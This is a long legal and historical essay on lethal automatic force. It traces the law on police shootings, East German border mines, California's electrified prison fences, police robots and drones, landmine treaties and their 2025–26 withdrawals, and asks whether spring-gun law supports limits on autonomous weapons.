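A landowner who sets a spring gun has to justify it by self-defence or the prevention of crime. The state also has the power to hold prisoners and stop travellers at a border, so *Bird* and *Katko* do not bind a police force or a prison department. A court could punish a farmer for setting a spring gun and allow a prison's lethal fence without contradicting itself, and American law has done roughly that.

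The reasons behind those decisions may still apply to the state, which also has to justify killing people. The rules on police force developed separately but have come to resemble the spring-gun rules.

### When police may kill

On the night of 3 October 1974, two Memphis police officers answered a call about a prowler. One of them, Elton Hymon, went behind the house and found fifteen-year-old Edward Garner crouching by a chain-link fence. Hymon shone a torch on him, saw no weapon and was reasonably sure Garner was unarmed. He shouted "police, halt". Garner began to climb the fence, and Hymon shot him in the back of the head. Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse from the house. Tennessee law allowed an officer to use "all the necessary means" to arrest a fleeing suspect.

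In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the United States Supreme Court held 6–3 that killing a suspect is a seizure, which must be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Justice White wrote that an officer may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and the officer has probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury. The officer must also give a warning where feasible.

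White refused to treat burglary as proof of danger, citing figures showing that only 3.8% of burglaries over ten years had involved violence. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that burglars committed about three-fifths of rapes and robberies in homes. Burke had faced the same disagreement in *Ceballos* and had also asked how dangerous the particular burglary was.

In 1990, a United Nations congress adopted a stricter standard, the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. Under these principles, police may intentionally kill with a firearm only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must normally identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time for the person to respond. The principles are not a treaty, but courts and UN bodies use them to interpret treaties.

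The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which says that nobody may be "arbitrarily deprived of his life". The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts that monitors the treaty, explains in *General comment No. 36* (2019) that police cannot use potentially lethal force to stop a convict from escaping unless the convict poses a serious and imminent threat to other people.

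In the same document, the committee thought that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. It concluded that states should not develop them or put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the state, but it is not a complete ban. The committee mentioned compassion without saying that the right to life requires it, so a state could still argue that an accurate enough machine meets the condition.

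The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to kill only with force that is "absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to British soldiers who had shot three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. The soldiers thought the three were about to set off a bomb, but the three were unarmed and had no detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers' honest belief, held for good reasons, justified their shots. But it found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life by the way it planned and controlled the operation. A state that installed an automatic gun would have to defend its planning, and would have trouble using the soldiers' defence, because nobody would hold any belief about the person the gun shot.

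### Automatic devices on the East German border

About two and a half million people left East Germany for West Germany between 1949 and 1961. East Germany then built the Berlin Wall and reinforced the whole border with mines and automatic-fire systems. The best known, the SM-70, was a cone of explosive and steel fragments fixed to the border fence. Like a spring gun, it fired when a fugitive disturbed a wire, and the explosion blasted the fragments along the fence.

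The European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) describes some of the victims of these devices. Klaus Seifert, who was eighteen, lost a leg to a landmine in 1971. He got across to the West and died there after a series of operations. In 1974 a fragmentation mine wounded Wolfgang Vogler. Guards dragged him to a lorry twenty minutes later. He reached a hospital two hours after that and died there. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border, while a private group counted 938. Both totals include people the guards shot.

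The GDR's published laws allowed its border guards much less force than their actual orders did. Under a 1982 statute, using a firearm was the most extreme form of force against a person, and guards could fire only to stop or arrest someone who appeared to have committed a serious crime, and only if milder methods had failed or had no prospect of success. They normally had to shout or fire a warning shot first. They were not to shoot at anyone who looked like a child, and they had to give first aid to the wounded. Their orders, however, were to arrest or "annihilate" people who crossed, and to protect the border at all costs.

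In July 1984 Sir Vincent Evans, the British member of the Human Rights Committee, criticised the automatic weapons at one of its meetings. He pointed out that the Covenant reserves the death penalty for the most serious crimes, and that crossing a frontier illegally could never be one of them. He called killing someone for it "simply a summary execution, without trial". Sherman had made a similar objection in Connecticut in 1840, when he contrasted a death by spring gun with trial by jury.

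After reunification, German courts convicted the GDR's former deputy defence minister Fritz Streletz, defence minister Heinz Kessler and head of state Egon Krenz, and sentenced them to between five and a half and seven and a half years in prison. Unlike the Brineys, who had wired their own shotgun, none of the three had laid a mine or fired a shot, and they were many ranks above those who had. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Streletz and Kessler had committed homicide through other people, because the border orders depended on decisions of the National Defence Council, to which both belonged.

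### What *Streletz* decided about the devices

The three men complained to the European Court that Germany had punished them for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, which Article 7 of the Convention forbids. They said GDR law had permitted the killings. In March 2001 the court unanimously rejected the complaint. It held that the border regime had flagrantly violated the GDR's own constitution, statutes and treaty obligations.

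The court gave two reasons in one sentence, condemning both the "automatic and indiscriminate effect" of the mines and automatic-fire systems and the categorical orders to the guards. It did not explain that phrase or say whether the devices would have been unlawful without the orders.

Krenz's case shows that the orders were enough for a conviction without the devices. He argued that the Council had already decided to remove the devices by the time he joined it in 1983, and the courts convicted him only for four deaths by shooting. The European Court noted that the GDR had stopped using the devices in about 1984 but had kept the orders until the Wall fell, and it upheld his conviction and the others. It is less clear whether the devices alone would have been enough. Five of the seven incidents behind Kessler's conviction involved mines, and that conviction also stood, but the court never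 examined those five deaths separately.

The court may have called these devices "indiscriminate" because they could not make the distinctions that the GDR's statutes required of guards, between children and adults and between serious and minor crimes. Simply crossing the border was usually not a serious crime. A wire also could not shout a warning. On this reading, the court's objection was close to Brickell's complaint that a spring gun responds only to touch. Otherwise the word is slightly odd, since almost everyone who reached the devices was trying to leave, and those were the people the GDR wanted to stop.

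The ruling is weaker as a precedent against automatic force in general, because the victims were unarmed and threatened nobody. A guard who saw them clearly would have had no right to kill them either. In that respect *Streletz* resembles *Katko*, which was decided on the value of life over property rather than on how the gun worked. *Streletz* does not decide whether a state may install a machine that fires only at someone who is about to kill.

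On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a former border guard, known as K.-H.W., who had shot a man swimming towards West Berlin in 1972. The court thought that even a private soldier could not blindly obey orders that so plainly violated human rights. This suggests a further objection to automatic devices such as mines, which remove the person who might refuse an order to kill or aim to miss. It is unclear how much that possibility protected fugitives, since GDR guards who killed someone were rewarded with medals, extra leave and, in one case, a bonus of 300 marks.

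The court has not treated every automatic device as unlawful in itself. In two cases about mines, the result depended largely on what the state had done to keep people away from them. Harvard Law School's *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006) summarises the first, in which a mine wounded nine-year-old Erkan Erol and other children as they gathered their sheep. Turkey had laid the mines near a village, on land where people used to graze animals. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, and stressed that it had not done enough to keep civilians out. In the later case, also about an injured child, a majority accepted the state's precautions because people behave unpredictably and complete protection was therefore impossible. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, strongly criticised that decision and sided with the two dissenting judges.

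### Lethal fences around California's prisons

On 8 November 1993, guards at California's Calipatria State Prison switched on a thirteen-foot fence carrying 4,000 volts and 650 milliamperes. A current of about 70 milliamperes is fatal, according to Prison Legal News' *California DOC Starts Use of Electric Fence*. By the late 1990s, 25 of the state's prisons had such fences. In March 2025, the state's corrections department described one still surrounding Kern Valley State Prison (CDCR, 2025).

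State legislators had authorised the fences in a bill that met only token opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Prison Prepares to Turn On 'Death Fence'* (1993). The department's rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Lethal Electrified Fences*, defines such a fence as one installed "for the lethal infliction of injury to escaping incarcerated persons". California therefore could not claim, as the Brineys had, that it wanted only to frighten people. As authority for the rule, the department cited provisions including California's *Penal Code section 2052*, which gives it a general power to erect any structure it considers necessary. Arkansas has a more specific statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Electric fencing*, that expressly allows high-voltage fences at medium- and maximum-security prisons and requires signs that read "deadly voltage" in English and Spanish.

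Whether a state may electrocute an escaping prisoner depends partly on whether a guard may shoot him. California's policy had long allowed guards to shoot anyone who touched the perimeter fence, on the theory that one escape could start a riot and endanger many lives. The Model Penal Code also lets a guard use deadly force if he believes it immediately necessary to prevent an escape from prison. Federal appeal courts have generally judged force against escaping convicts under the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments, which is much harder for a prisoner to invoke than *Garner*. Calipatria's warden, K. W. Prunty, relied on the guards' existing power when he told reporters, "We already had a lethal perimeter." His argument is the "were he present" rule applied to the state, since the fence does what a guard in the tower could lawfully have done.

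But the policy let guards fire a warning shot, or hold their fire if a prisoner had collapsed or surrendered. The guards' union had supported the bill, but its lobbyist, Jeff Thompson, now complained that "we're losing the human factor". The union also had jobs to protect, because the prison planned to staff only two of its twelve gun towers, but Thompson's complaint is the same one Burke made about spring guns.

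### Warnings, inner fences and deaths

The electrified fence stands between two ordinary fences topped with razor wire, so nobody can brush against it by accident. California's regulation requires warning signs on the inner and outer perimeters, an inspection at least once a shift, and someone trained to switch off the current before anyone enters the area. At Calipatria, the exercise yards are in the middle of the prison, and the prisoners cannot see the fence. A child chasing a ball or a firefighter with an axe is therefore very unlikely to touch it, which largely solves the problem that most worried Suffield and Burke, the death of innocent strangers.

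It does not protect a prisoner whom nobody needed to kill. A man may climb the fence because he is mentally ill or because other prisoners are chasing him with knives, and he may not intend to hurt anyone outside. A guard, unlike the fence, might find some of this out.

The fence's defenders answered that prisoners choose the danger. Ed Royce, who had sponsored the bill, said prisoners "know the consequences in advance". Justice Holroyd had said much the same about the nut-gatherer in *Ilott v. Wilkes*. In both cases, a warning sign does not give anyone a right to kill that he did not already have. The signs make the fence fairer to prisoners, but its justification still depends on the guards' power to shoot.

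The Los Angeles Times' *Changes Made to Keep Electrified Prison Fences From Killing Birds* reports that the fences had killed more than 3,000 birds, including 145 burrowing owls. Neither that article nor Clarke's *Lethal Prison Electric Fences May Violate International Law* gives a number for prisoners. A low number would not settle the argument, because it could mean either that the fences deter escapes or that few prisoners would have tried to escape anyway.

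Escapes had already fallen from 441 in 1972 to 72 in 1991 before California built the fences, and all but 27 of those 72 were from low-security camps. The state built the fences mainly to save money, and officials hoped to save $42 million a year on guards. *California Electrified Fences* (Hoffmann, Straughn and colleagues, 1996) reported an average saving of $1.5 million a year for each prison. It also explained that touching the fence sends a radio alarm to a patrol vehicle that circles the prison day and night. A fence with a weaker current could send the same alarm, and the patrol could then decide what to do.

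Clarke describes two less deadly designs. One only stuns a climber, and the other only detects him and alerts the guards. From 2006 the federal prison system equipped seven or more prisons with fences that give a painful shock at the first touch and a lethal one at the second. The first shock warns the prisoner and gives him a chance to turn back, but the second kills him even if he is harmless.

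### Legal challenges to the fences

In 1993 the Prison Law Center, a prisoners' rights group, hinted it might sue. One of its lawyers said the fences would in effect impose a death penalty for trying to escape. Clarke quotes Nila Bala of the think tank R Street, who said years later that the question had never really reached the Supreme Court. She expected a court to apply the Eighth Amendment and defer to prison officials.

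International law would be a better basis for a challenge. Alison Leal Parker of Human Rights Watch argues that any system guarding a prison must consider whether lethal force is strictly necessary, which an automatic fence cannot do. General Comment 36 supports her argument by ruling out lethal force against escaping convicts who pose no serious and imminent threat. A past crime does not show that a man on a fence is about to kill someone, even though many of the men in these prisons have committed murder or armed robbery. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared it not directly enforceable in American courts, so a prisoner cannot simply sue under it.

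The birds had better legal protection under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918, and federal wildlife officials negotiated with the prisons for almost five years. The state then spent about $3.4 million on nets at 13 prisons, which cut bird deaths by 90%.

The fences are in some ways uncomfortably similar to the East German border devices. Both governments placed automatic devices behind other barriers to stop people from leaving, and the people they confined generally knew the danger. The important difference is that East Germans had a right to leave their country, while convicted prisoners have no right to leave prison. The European Convention allows states to use lethal force to prevent the escape of "a person lawfully detained", so a prison fence has a legitimate aim that the border devices lacked. But the force must still be absolutely necessary, and California would find it hard to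 show this for a fence that kills every prisoner who touches it. American law tolerates the fence mainly because guards have so much legal freedom to shoot.

### The Dallas robot

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers at the end of a protest in Dallas. Police cornered him in a college building, where he exchanged fire with them and talked to a negotiator. After the talks failed, officers attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated the charge, killing him. Dallas's police chief, David Brown, said that other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved.

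This was probably the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone, but legally it was closer to a rifle shot than to a spring gun. Burke objected to spring guns because they fire when nobody is there to see who has come or to hold back. In Dallas, the officers were a short distance away and knew who Johnson was and what he had done. They had tried to persuade him to surrender, and they could have called off the attack at any point before they set off the charge.

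The use of force still had to be lawful. It probably satisfied *Garner*, because Johnson had just murdered five people and was still armed. It is less clear that killing him was strictly unavoidable, as the Basic Principles require. Police had surrounded him, so they could perhaps have pulled back and waited. But he could still shoot any officer who came within range, and he claimed to have planted bombs.

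Distance also removes one of the usual justifications for a police shooting. An officer facing a gunman may fire to save his own life, but an officer operating a robot from another room is not in danger himself, so he has to show that somebody else is. A robot can also make it easier to wait, as Arkin argued about war, so a police force that uses one to kill should have to explain why it did not wait.

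Police also can't fire an explosive as a warning, and the blast may reach a hostage behind a wall. The operator has a narrower view through a camera than someone in the room would, and may misjudge a gesture or lose the signal. Many critics worry most that police will kill more readily when no officer is at risk, but one case in Dallas is too little evidence to tell whether they are right.

### San Francisco's vote and reversal

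A 2021 California law requires local politicians to approve police policies on military equipment, so San Francisco had to decide on a general rule for police robots. An early draft of the city's policy would have forbidden police to use robots as force against anyone. The police department replaced this with a rule that allowed officers to kill with robots when the risk to the lives of the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other available force option.

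On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three. It added a requirement that only a few senior officers could authorise such an attack, and only after considering or trying other methods. The police department said it had no plans to fit its robots with guns, but that it might use one to carry an explosive, as Dallas had. After a week of protests, the board reversed its decision. It temporarily barred the police from using robots to kill and sent the question back to a committee.

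The approved policy would have met most of the judges' complaints about spring guns, since it required an imminent threat and a decision by a senior officer. The protesters, however, mainly feared that police would use the robots more widely over time, and most often against Black residents and in poorer neighbourhoods. These are objections to giving the police more power to kill. They would apply to a sniper's rifle too, and a robot strengthens them only if it makes killing easier.

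The policy's supporters could fairly reply that a complete ban might lead to deaths. If a barricaded gunman is shooting schoolchildren, a robot may save both the children and the officers who would otherwise have to go in. Opponents would have to either reject using the robot even then or trust the police to improvise, as officers in Dallas did without a written rule.

### Armed police drones

American laws on armed police drones vary. In 2015 North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones but did not ban weapons such as tear gas and stun guns. Maine forbids its police to use any weaponised drone. The 2018 federal ban on armed drones has no exception for police, who would need authorisation from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly one. Lawmakers have been more lenient about police robots on the ground. A 2026 Massachusetts bill that would ban armed robots exempts some police uses.

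Companies have been interested in less deadly weapons. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for a drone that could stun a gunman in a school. Nine members of its ethics board resigned in protest, and the company paused the project. The critics objected partly to the constant surveillance such a system would need. They were not objecting to automated firing, because a human operator would have decided when to fire.

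In March 2025 a Haitian government task force began attacking gangs in Port-au-Prince with small drones carrying explosives. Relatives and activists told the Associated Press that drones aimed at suspected gang members killed at least eight children in the Cité Soleil district on 20 September.

People flew those drones, so the deaths cannot be blamed on a machine misinterpreting its sensor data. They show that human control is a weak safeguard when a remote operator attacks a crowded street with an explosive. Haiti's gangs are heavily armed and have driven the police out of much of the capital, so the government had a strong case for using force against them. But the Basic Principles allowed it to kill a gang member intentionally only when no lesser force would protect life, and a drone operator who attacks a gathering can rarely know that everyone there meets that condition.

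### Guns and towers at borders

South Korea and Israel have used guns on fixed mounts to guard hostile borders. In 2006 Samsung presented the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea that could detect a person, demand a password and fire. Accounts differ on whether it could fire without an operator's approval. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, built a turret that could originally fire by itself. The company's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that customers had asked for safeguards, so an operator now had to enter a password before the turret would fire.

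Israel mounted remote-controlled machine guns along its barrier with Gaza. Soldiers in control rooms watched screens and fired the guns. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to bomb the guns and their communications towers, leaving the operators unable to see or shoot. In 2022 the Israeli army also installed remote-controlled launchers for tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at two places in the West Bank where Palestinians often protested. Both South Korea and Israel face armed enemies across these borders, so the law of war may govern some of the shots, but the rules on policing still apply to a farmer who wanders too close or a teenager throwing stones.

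The United States has automated surveillance at its border but not the use of deadly force. The budget law that Donald Trump signed on 4 July 2025 gave the border agency about $6.2 billion for technology. The agency can spend this money on surveillance towers only if they have passed tests of their ability to detect, identify, classify and track people or vehicles without continuous human control. The towers are unarmed and send alerts to agents, who decide whether to go and look.

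Connecting a gun to one of these towers would be fairly easy, but very hard to defend legally. A first illegal entry into the United States is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of six months. A gun that shot people for crossing would fail the test in *Garner* for the same reason the vineyard owner lost in *Hooker v. Miller*. A gun that fired only at armed people would still have to distinguish a smuggler about to shoot from a rancher carrying a rifle on his own land.

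Even if such a shooting were clearly unlawful, the victim's family might get nothing. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons threaten the right to a remedy, which requires states to prosecute serious human rights violations and provide reparation. That right is already weak at the American border when a person does the shooting. In 2010 a Border Patrol agent standing in Texas shot Sergio Hernández, an unarmed fifteen-year-old, on the Mexican side. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that his parents could not sue the agent for damages under the Constitution.

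## Landmines and autonomous weapons in war

The domestic rule does not carry over to war unchanged, because it depends on whether the person harmed posed a threat. A farmer who shoots a burglar asleep in a barn commits a serious crime, and Katko and the man in the Iowa vineyard won their cases because they had endangered no one. Soldiers cannot rely on that argument. In an armed conflict, the other side may bomb a barracks and kill a soldier sleeping there, even though he threatens nobody at the time.

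### Soldiers, civilians and trespassers

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies only during armed conflict. It treats members of a state's armed forces, except medics and chaplains, as combatants. Combatants may kill enemy combatants without committing murder. The enemy may also kill them at any time, even when they are retreating or resting, unless they have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become too badly hurt to fight. The law protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

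A soldier is therefore a lawful target because he is a soldier, whereas force against a trespasser is lawful only because of what the trespasser is doing. A civilian who picks up a rifle is closer to the trespasser. In *Killing in War* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that the legal rule does not match morality, because soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right to life. He accepts, though, that the law should treat both sides alike.

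The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out three rules that limit attacks. These rules also bind states that have not joined the protocol, as customary law, which develops from what states do because they believe the law requires it.

The principle of distinction requires armies to attack only fighters and military objectives, not civilians. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that they are. A householder must also identify the right person, but he is looking for a threat. An unarmed man running away is not a threat, though an unarmed soldier running away is still a lawful target in war.

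Proportionality in war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Proportionality in defence instead compares the force used on a person with the harm that person threatens. The wartime test counts harm to civilians but not to enemy soldiers. It also permits attacks that will probably kill bystanders, which domestic law almost never does. A commander may blow up an important ammunition depot knowing that the blast will probably kill two civilians next door. A shopkeeper who dynamited a burglar knowing that the blast would probably kill two neighbours would be guilty of murder if they died, regardless of the value of the stock he saved.

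Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one. Burke and Brickell complained that a spring gun could take none of these precautions. But the precautions protect civilians, and a soldier does not have to warn an enemy before shooting him.

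The law of war is more lenient about mistakes than the tort rule in § 85 of the *Second Restatement*. It judges a commander by the information reasonably available when he made the decision, while § 85 does not excuse even a reasonable mistake by the person who set the device.

### Sea mines and booby-traps

For more than a century, states have restricted weapons that their victims set off. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many broke loose and drifted. China was neutral, but its delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese people, many of them in fishing boats and junks.

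The conference adopted a convention that prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the navy that laid them loses control of them, and anchored contact mines unless they become harmless when they break loose. A navy that lays anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. If it stops watching them, it must announce where they are as soon as military needs allow. The convention left contact mines lawful but limited how long they could stay dangerous while uncontrolled. The closest parallel in spring-gun law is the English exemption for houses, which ends each day at sunrise.

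Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers mines and booby-traps on land. It defines a booby-trap as a device that kills or injures unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or "performs an apparently safe act". The Brineys' shotgun would fit this definition, since opening a bedroom door is an apparently safe act. The protocol forbids attaching booby-traps to toys, food, graves, medical equipment or wounded people, among other things, and restricts their use in towns where troops are not fighting. It does not ban them outright, so soldiers may still, for example, wire a grenade to the door of an abandoned command post.

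The protocol relies on timers for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, at least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up feature must leave no more than one in a thousand working after 120 days. An army may lay longer-lasting mines by hand if it marks and fences the area and has troops watch it to keep civilians out.

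Many governments thought these rules were too weak. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, had asked military experts to study 26 conflicts since the beginning of the Second World War. According to the ICRC's *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), the experts found that armies had rarely used anti-personnel mines as the law and military doctrine required. Doing so was extremely difficult even for well-trained professional armies.

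### Why the Ottawa Convention bans a tripwire but not a switch

Under the Ottawa Convention of 1997, states promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The convention's definition, quoted in Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*, covers a mine designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

The definition therefore depends on the trigger. A Claymore mine stands above the ground and fires metal fragments in one direction. A soldier can set it off with a switch or attach a tripwire so that the victim sets it off. The convention permits the switch and prohibits the tripwire, as Landmine Monitor's *Claymore Mines* (2002) explains. Human Rights Watch (2007) reported that officials chairing the convention's committees had urged governments to permanently remove the parts that allow a victim to set off the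 mine.

The distinction between mines that a soldier detonates and mines that the victim sets off is the nearest parallel in the law of war to the spring-gun rule. The explosive and the fragments are the same, and the only difference is whether a person decides to fire. A soldier with a switch can see whether the figure on the path is an enemy or a woman carrying firewood, and can let either of them pass. The ICRC likewise contrasted mines with weapons that somebody must aim and fire, saying that a mine kills or maims a child playing football just as readily as a soldier on patrol.

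The convention covers "smart" mines that self-destruct as well as long-lasting ones, although a ban on long-lasting mines alone would have been easier to agree. In *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Maslen and Herby (1998) describe other exceptions that governments sought at the final negotiations in Oslo, which both attended for the ICRC. One state wanted permission to use mines in exceptional circumstances for its national security. The other delegations rejected this because they thought it would undermine the whole treaty. Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. This also failed, at least partly because nobody believed such mines existed or that anyone was developing them.

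The answer to Australia matters for autonomous weapons because one of the reasons for refusing the exemption would not apply to a mine that could recognise soldiers. The convention would still ban such a mine, because a person's presence would set it off.

The convention also leaves out anti-vehicle mines, although a vehicle sets them off without any soldier deciding to fire. The ICRC says that they usually need 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure, compared with 0.5 to 50 for an anti-personnel mine, and that armies use fewer of them and deminers find them more easily. Civilian vehicles such as buses can still set them off. The negotiators therefore did not treat the lack of a human decision as a sufficient reason for a ban. The mines they banned also caused the most civilian casualties and, in the ICRC's view, had only limited military value.

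Few autonomous weapons fall under the convention, which defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground that explodes when a person or vehicle comes close. A sentry gun fires bullets and does not explode, and a drone in flight is not on the ground. But a drone designed to land beside a path and explode when it recognised a soldier might well count as an anti-personnel mine.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

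Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left in December 2025 and Finland on 10 January 2026. Poland left on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty still binds 162 states.

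All five countries gave Russia as their reason. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) described growing threats to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus, and said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". In *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, Stubb acknowledged that Finland faced no immediate military threat. But Finland has a long border with Russia, which never joined the convention. He promised that Finland would keep its mines in storage and lay none in peacetime.

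*Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), found that the biggest factor in Finland's decision was how the war in Ukraine had changed Finnish views of Russian strategy and tactics, though politics, population and money also played a part. Finland plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*.

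Ukraine cannot leave in the same way, because a withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the convention. Its government says that Russia's mass use of mines has given the aggressor an unfair advantage. The other members replied in December that the convention does not allow suspension. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine* calls Ukraine's use and production of mines the most serious violations in the convention's history, but notes that Russia uses them on a far greater scale.

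The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an interim policy to replace President Biden's tighter limits (Department of War, 2025). Senior regional commanders may now authorise mines anywhere in the world for major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The mines must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up feature that disables them. According to the memo, mines slow attackers and steer them towards American firepower, using fewer troops and munitions. Hegseth also told the services to look at systems that operators could switch on remotely against an imminent or probable threat and switch off afterwards. Operators would control when such a system was active but would not choose its victims.

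These governments argue much like Combs, the Kentucky storekeeper who set a gun instead of hiring a guard. Finland's argument is stronger because invading soldiers threaten lives and Finnish troops could lawfully shoot them in person. The objection is that mines also harm civilians. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Syria, casualties rose by more than half as families returned home after the Assad government fell. These figures include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so they do not measure the harm that fenced and recorded minefields would cause.

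The withdrawals also show that a state can leave the treaty by giving six months' notice. Domestic bans do not have this weakness, because a private defendant such as Holbrook cannot opt out of tort law.

### The argument from spring guns to autonomous weapons

Someone who wants to use the spring-gun cases against autonomous weapons might argue as follows:

1. Like a spring gun, an autonomous weapon system fires with no person at the trigger.
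2. The law banned spring guns because they had no person at the trigger.
3. So the law should ban autonomous weapons.

The first premise is true. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may choose the area, the hours and the type of target, but does not know whom it will hit, just as the Brineys did not know whom their spring gun would hit. An autonomous weapon differs in this way from a missile that locks onto a target the pilot has picked. But the premise leaves out large differences between autonomous weapons and spring guns. A spring gun responds to a pull on a wire. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that modern sensors can measure an object's shape and speed, determine what it is made of, intercept its communications and watch it for long periods before an attack. An operator can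 also supervise some autonomous weapons and override them.

Another difference that counts against autonomous weapons is that they can be harder to avoid. People could stay safe from a spring gun by keeping out of the barn where it was set. An armed drone can search for its victims, so staying off other people's property does not keep them safe. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

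The second premise is much weaker. Most of the leading cases would have ended the same way even if the gun had identified its victim perfectly. Katko was stealing, and the Brineys lost because the law does not allow maiming a person to protect property such as fruit jars. Parliament banned most spring guns regardless of whom they hit, but it exempted those set in houses at night, even though no person fired those either.

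The "were he present" rule would even allow some autonomous weapons. If a commander could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier in person, a machine could lawfully shoot him too. But if the machine killed a farmer, the rule would impose liability even if the mistake was reasonable. A government that adopted this tort rule for war could therefore use autonomous weapons, but it would have to pay heavy damages for every error.

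The best support for the second premise is Burke's and Brickell's objection that a spring gun has no discretion. But both also relied on the view that life is worth more than property, and neither had to decide a case in which the victim was a lawful target.

A more modest argument avoids these problems. The law restricted spring guns partly because they could not distinguish one person from another or hold fire when circumstances changed. To the extent that an autonomous weapon has the same defects, the same reason for restricting it applies. This supports limits on where and when armies use such weapons, which could loosen as the machines improve, but not a permanent ban.

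### Combatant status

Defenders of autonomous weapons can object to the comparison because soldiers, unlike trespassers, are lawful targets. The life-over-property rule therefore does not apply in war, but a weapon must still identify soldiers and recognise when they have stopped being lawful targets. A machine that identifies soldiers by their uniforms would kill an infantryman who had dropped his rifle and raised his hands, which is a war crime if a soldier does it knowingly. Lord Suffield raised the same problem in 1827 with his example of a burglar willing to surrender in the drawing-room.

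The objection is much weaker in the many wars where fighters wear no uniform. Only conduct distinguishes a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his goats. A machine that has to judge conduct must make almost the same judgment as a householder who finds a stranger in the hall.

### Better sensors and empty deserts

Schmitt was replying to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality. He accused the organisation of confusing whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used it unlawfully. For example, a rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it.

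Schmitt argues that a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful, because some battlefields contain no civilians. An army could release it against tanks in a remote desert, or a navy could use it far from shipping lanes. He compares it with the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, which were lawful against troops in open desert but plainly unlawful against cities.

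Spring-gun law similarly distinguished between a bedroom at night and an open wood. But the history of landmines gives reason to doubt that armies would observe such a distinction. Mines were also lawful in empty country, and the ICRC's study of 26 conflicts found that armies rarely observed the limits. Deserts also have herders and smugglers, and front lines move. However, the owner of an autonomous weapon can recall it or let its battery run down, so unlike an old mine, it need not endanger a child thirty years later.

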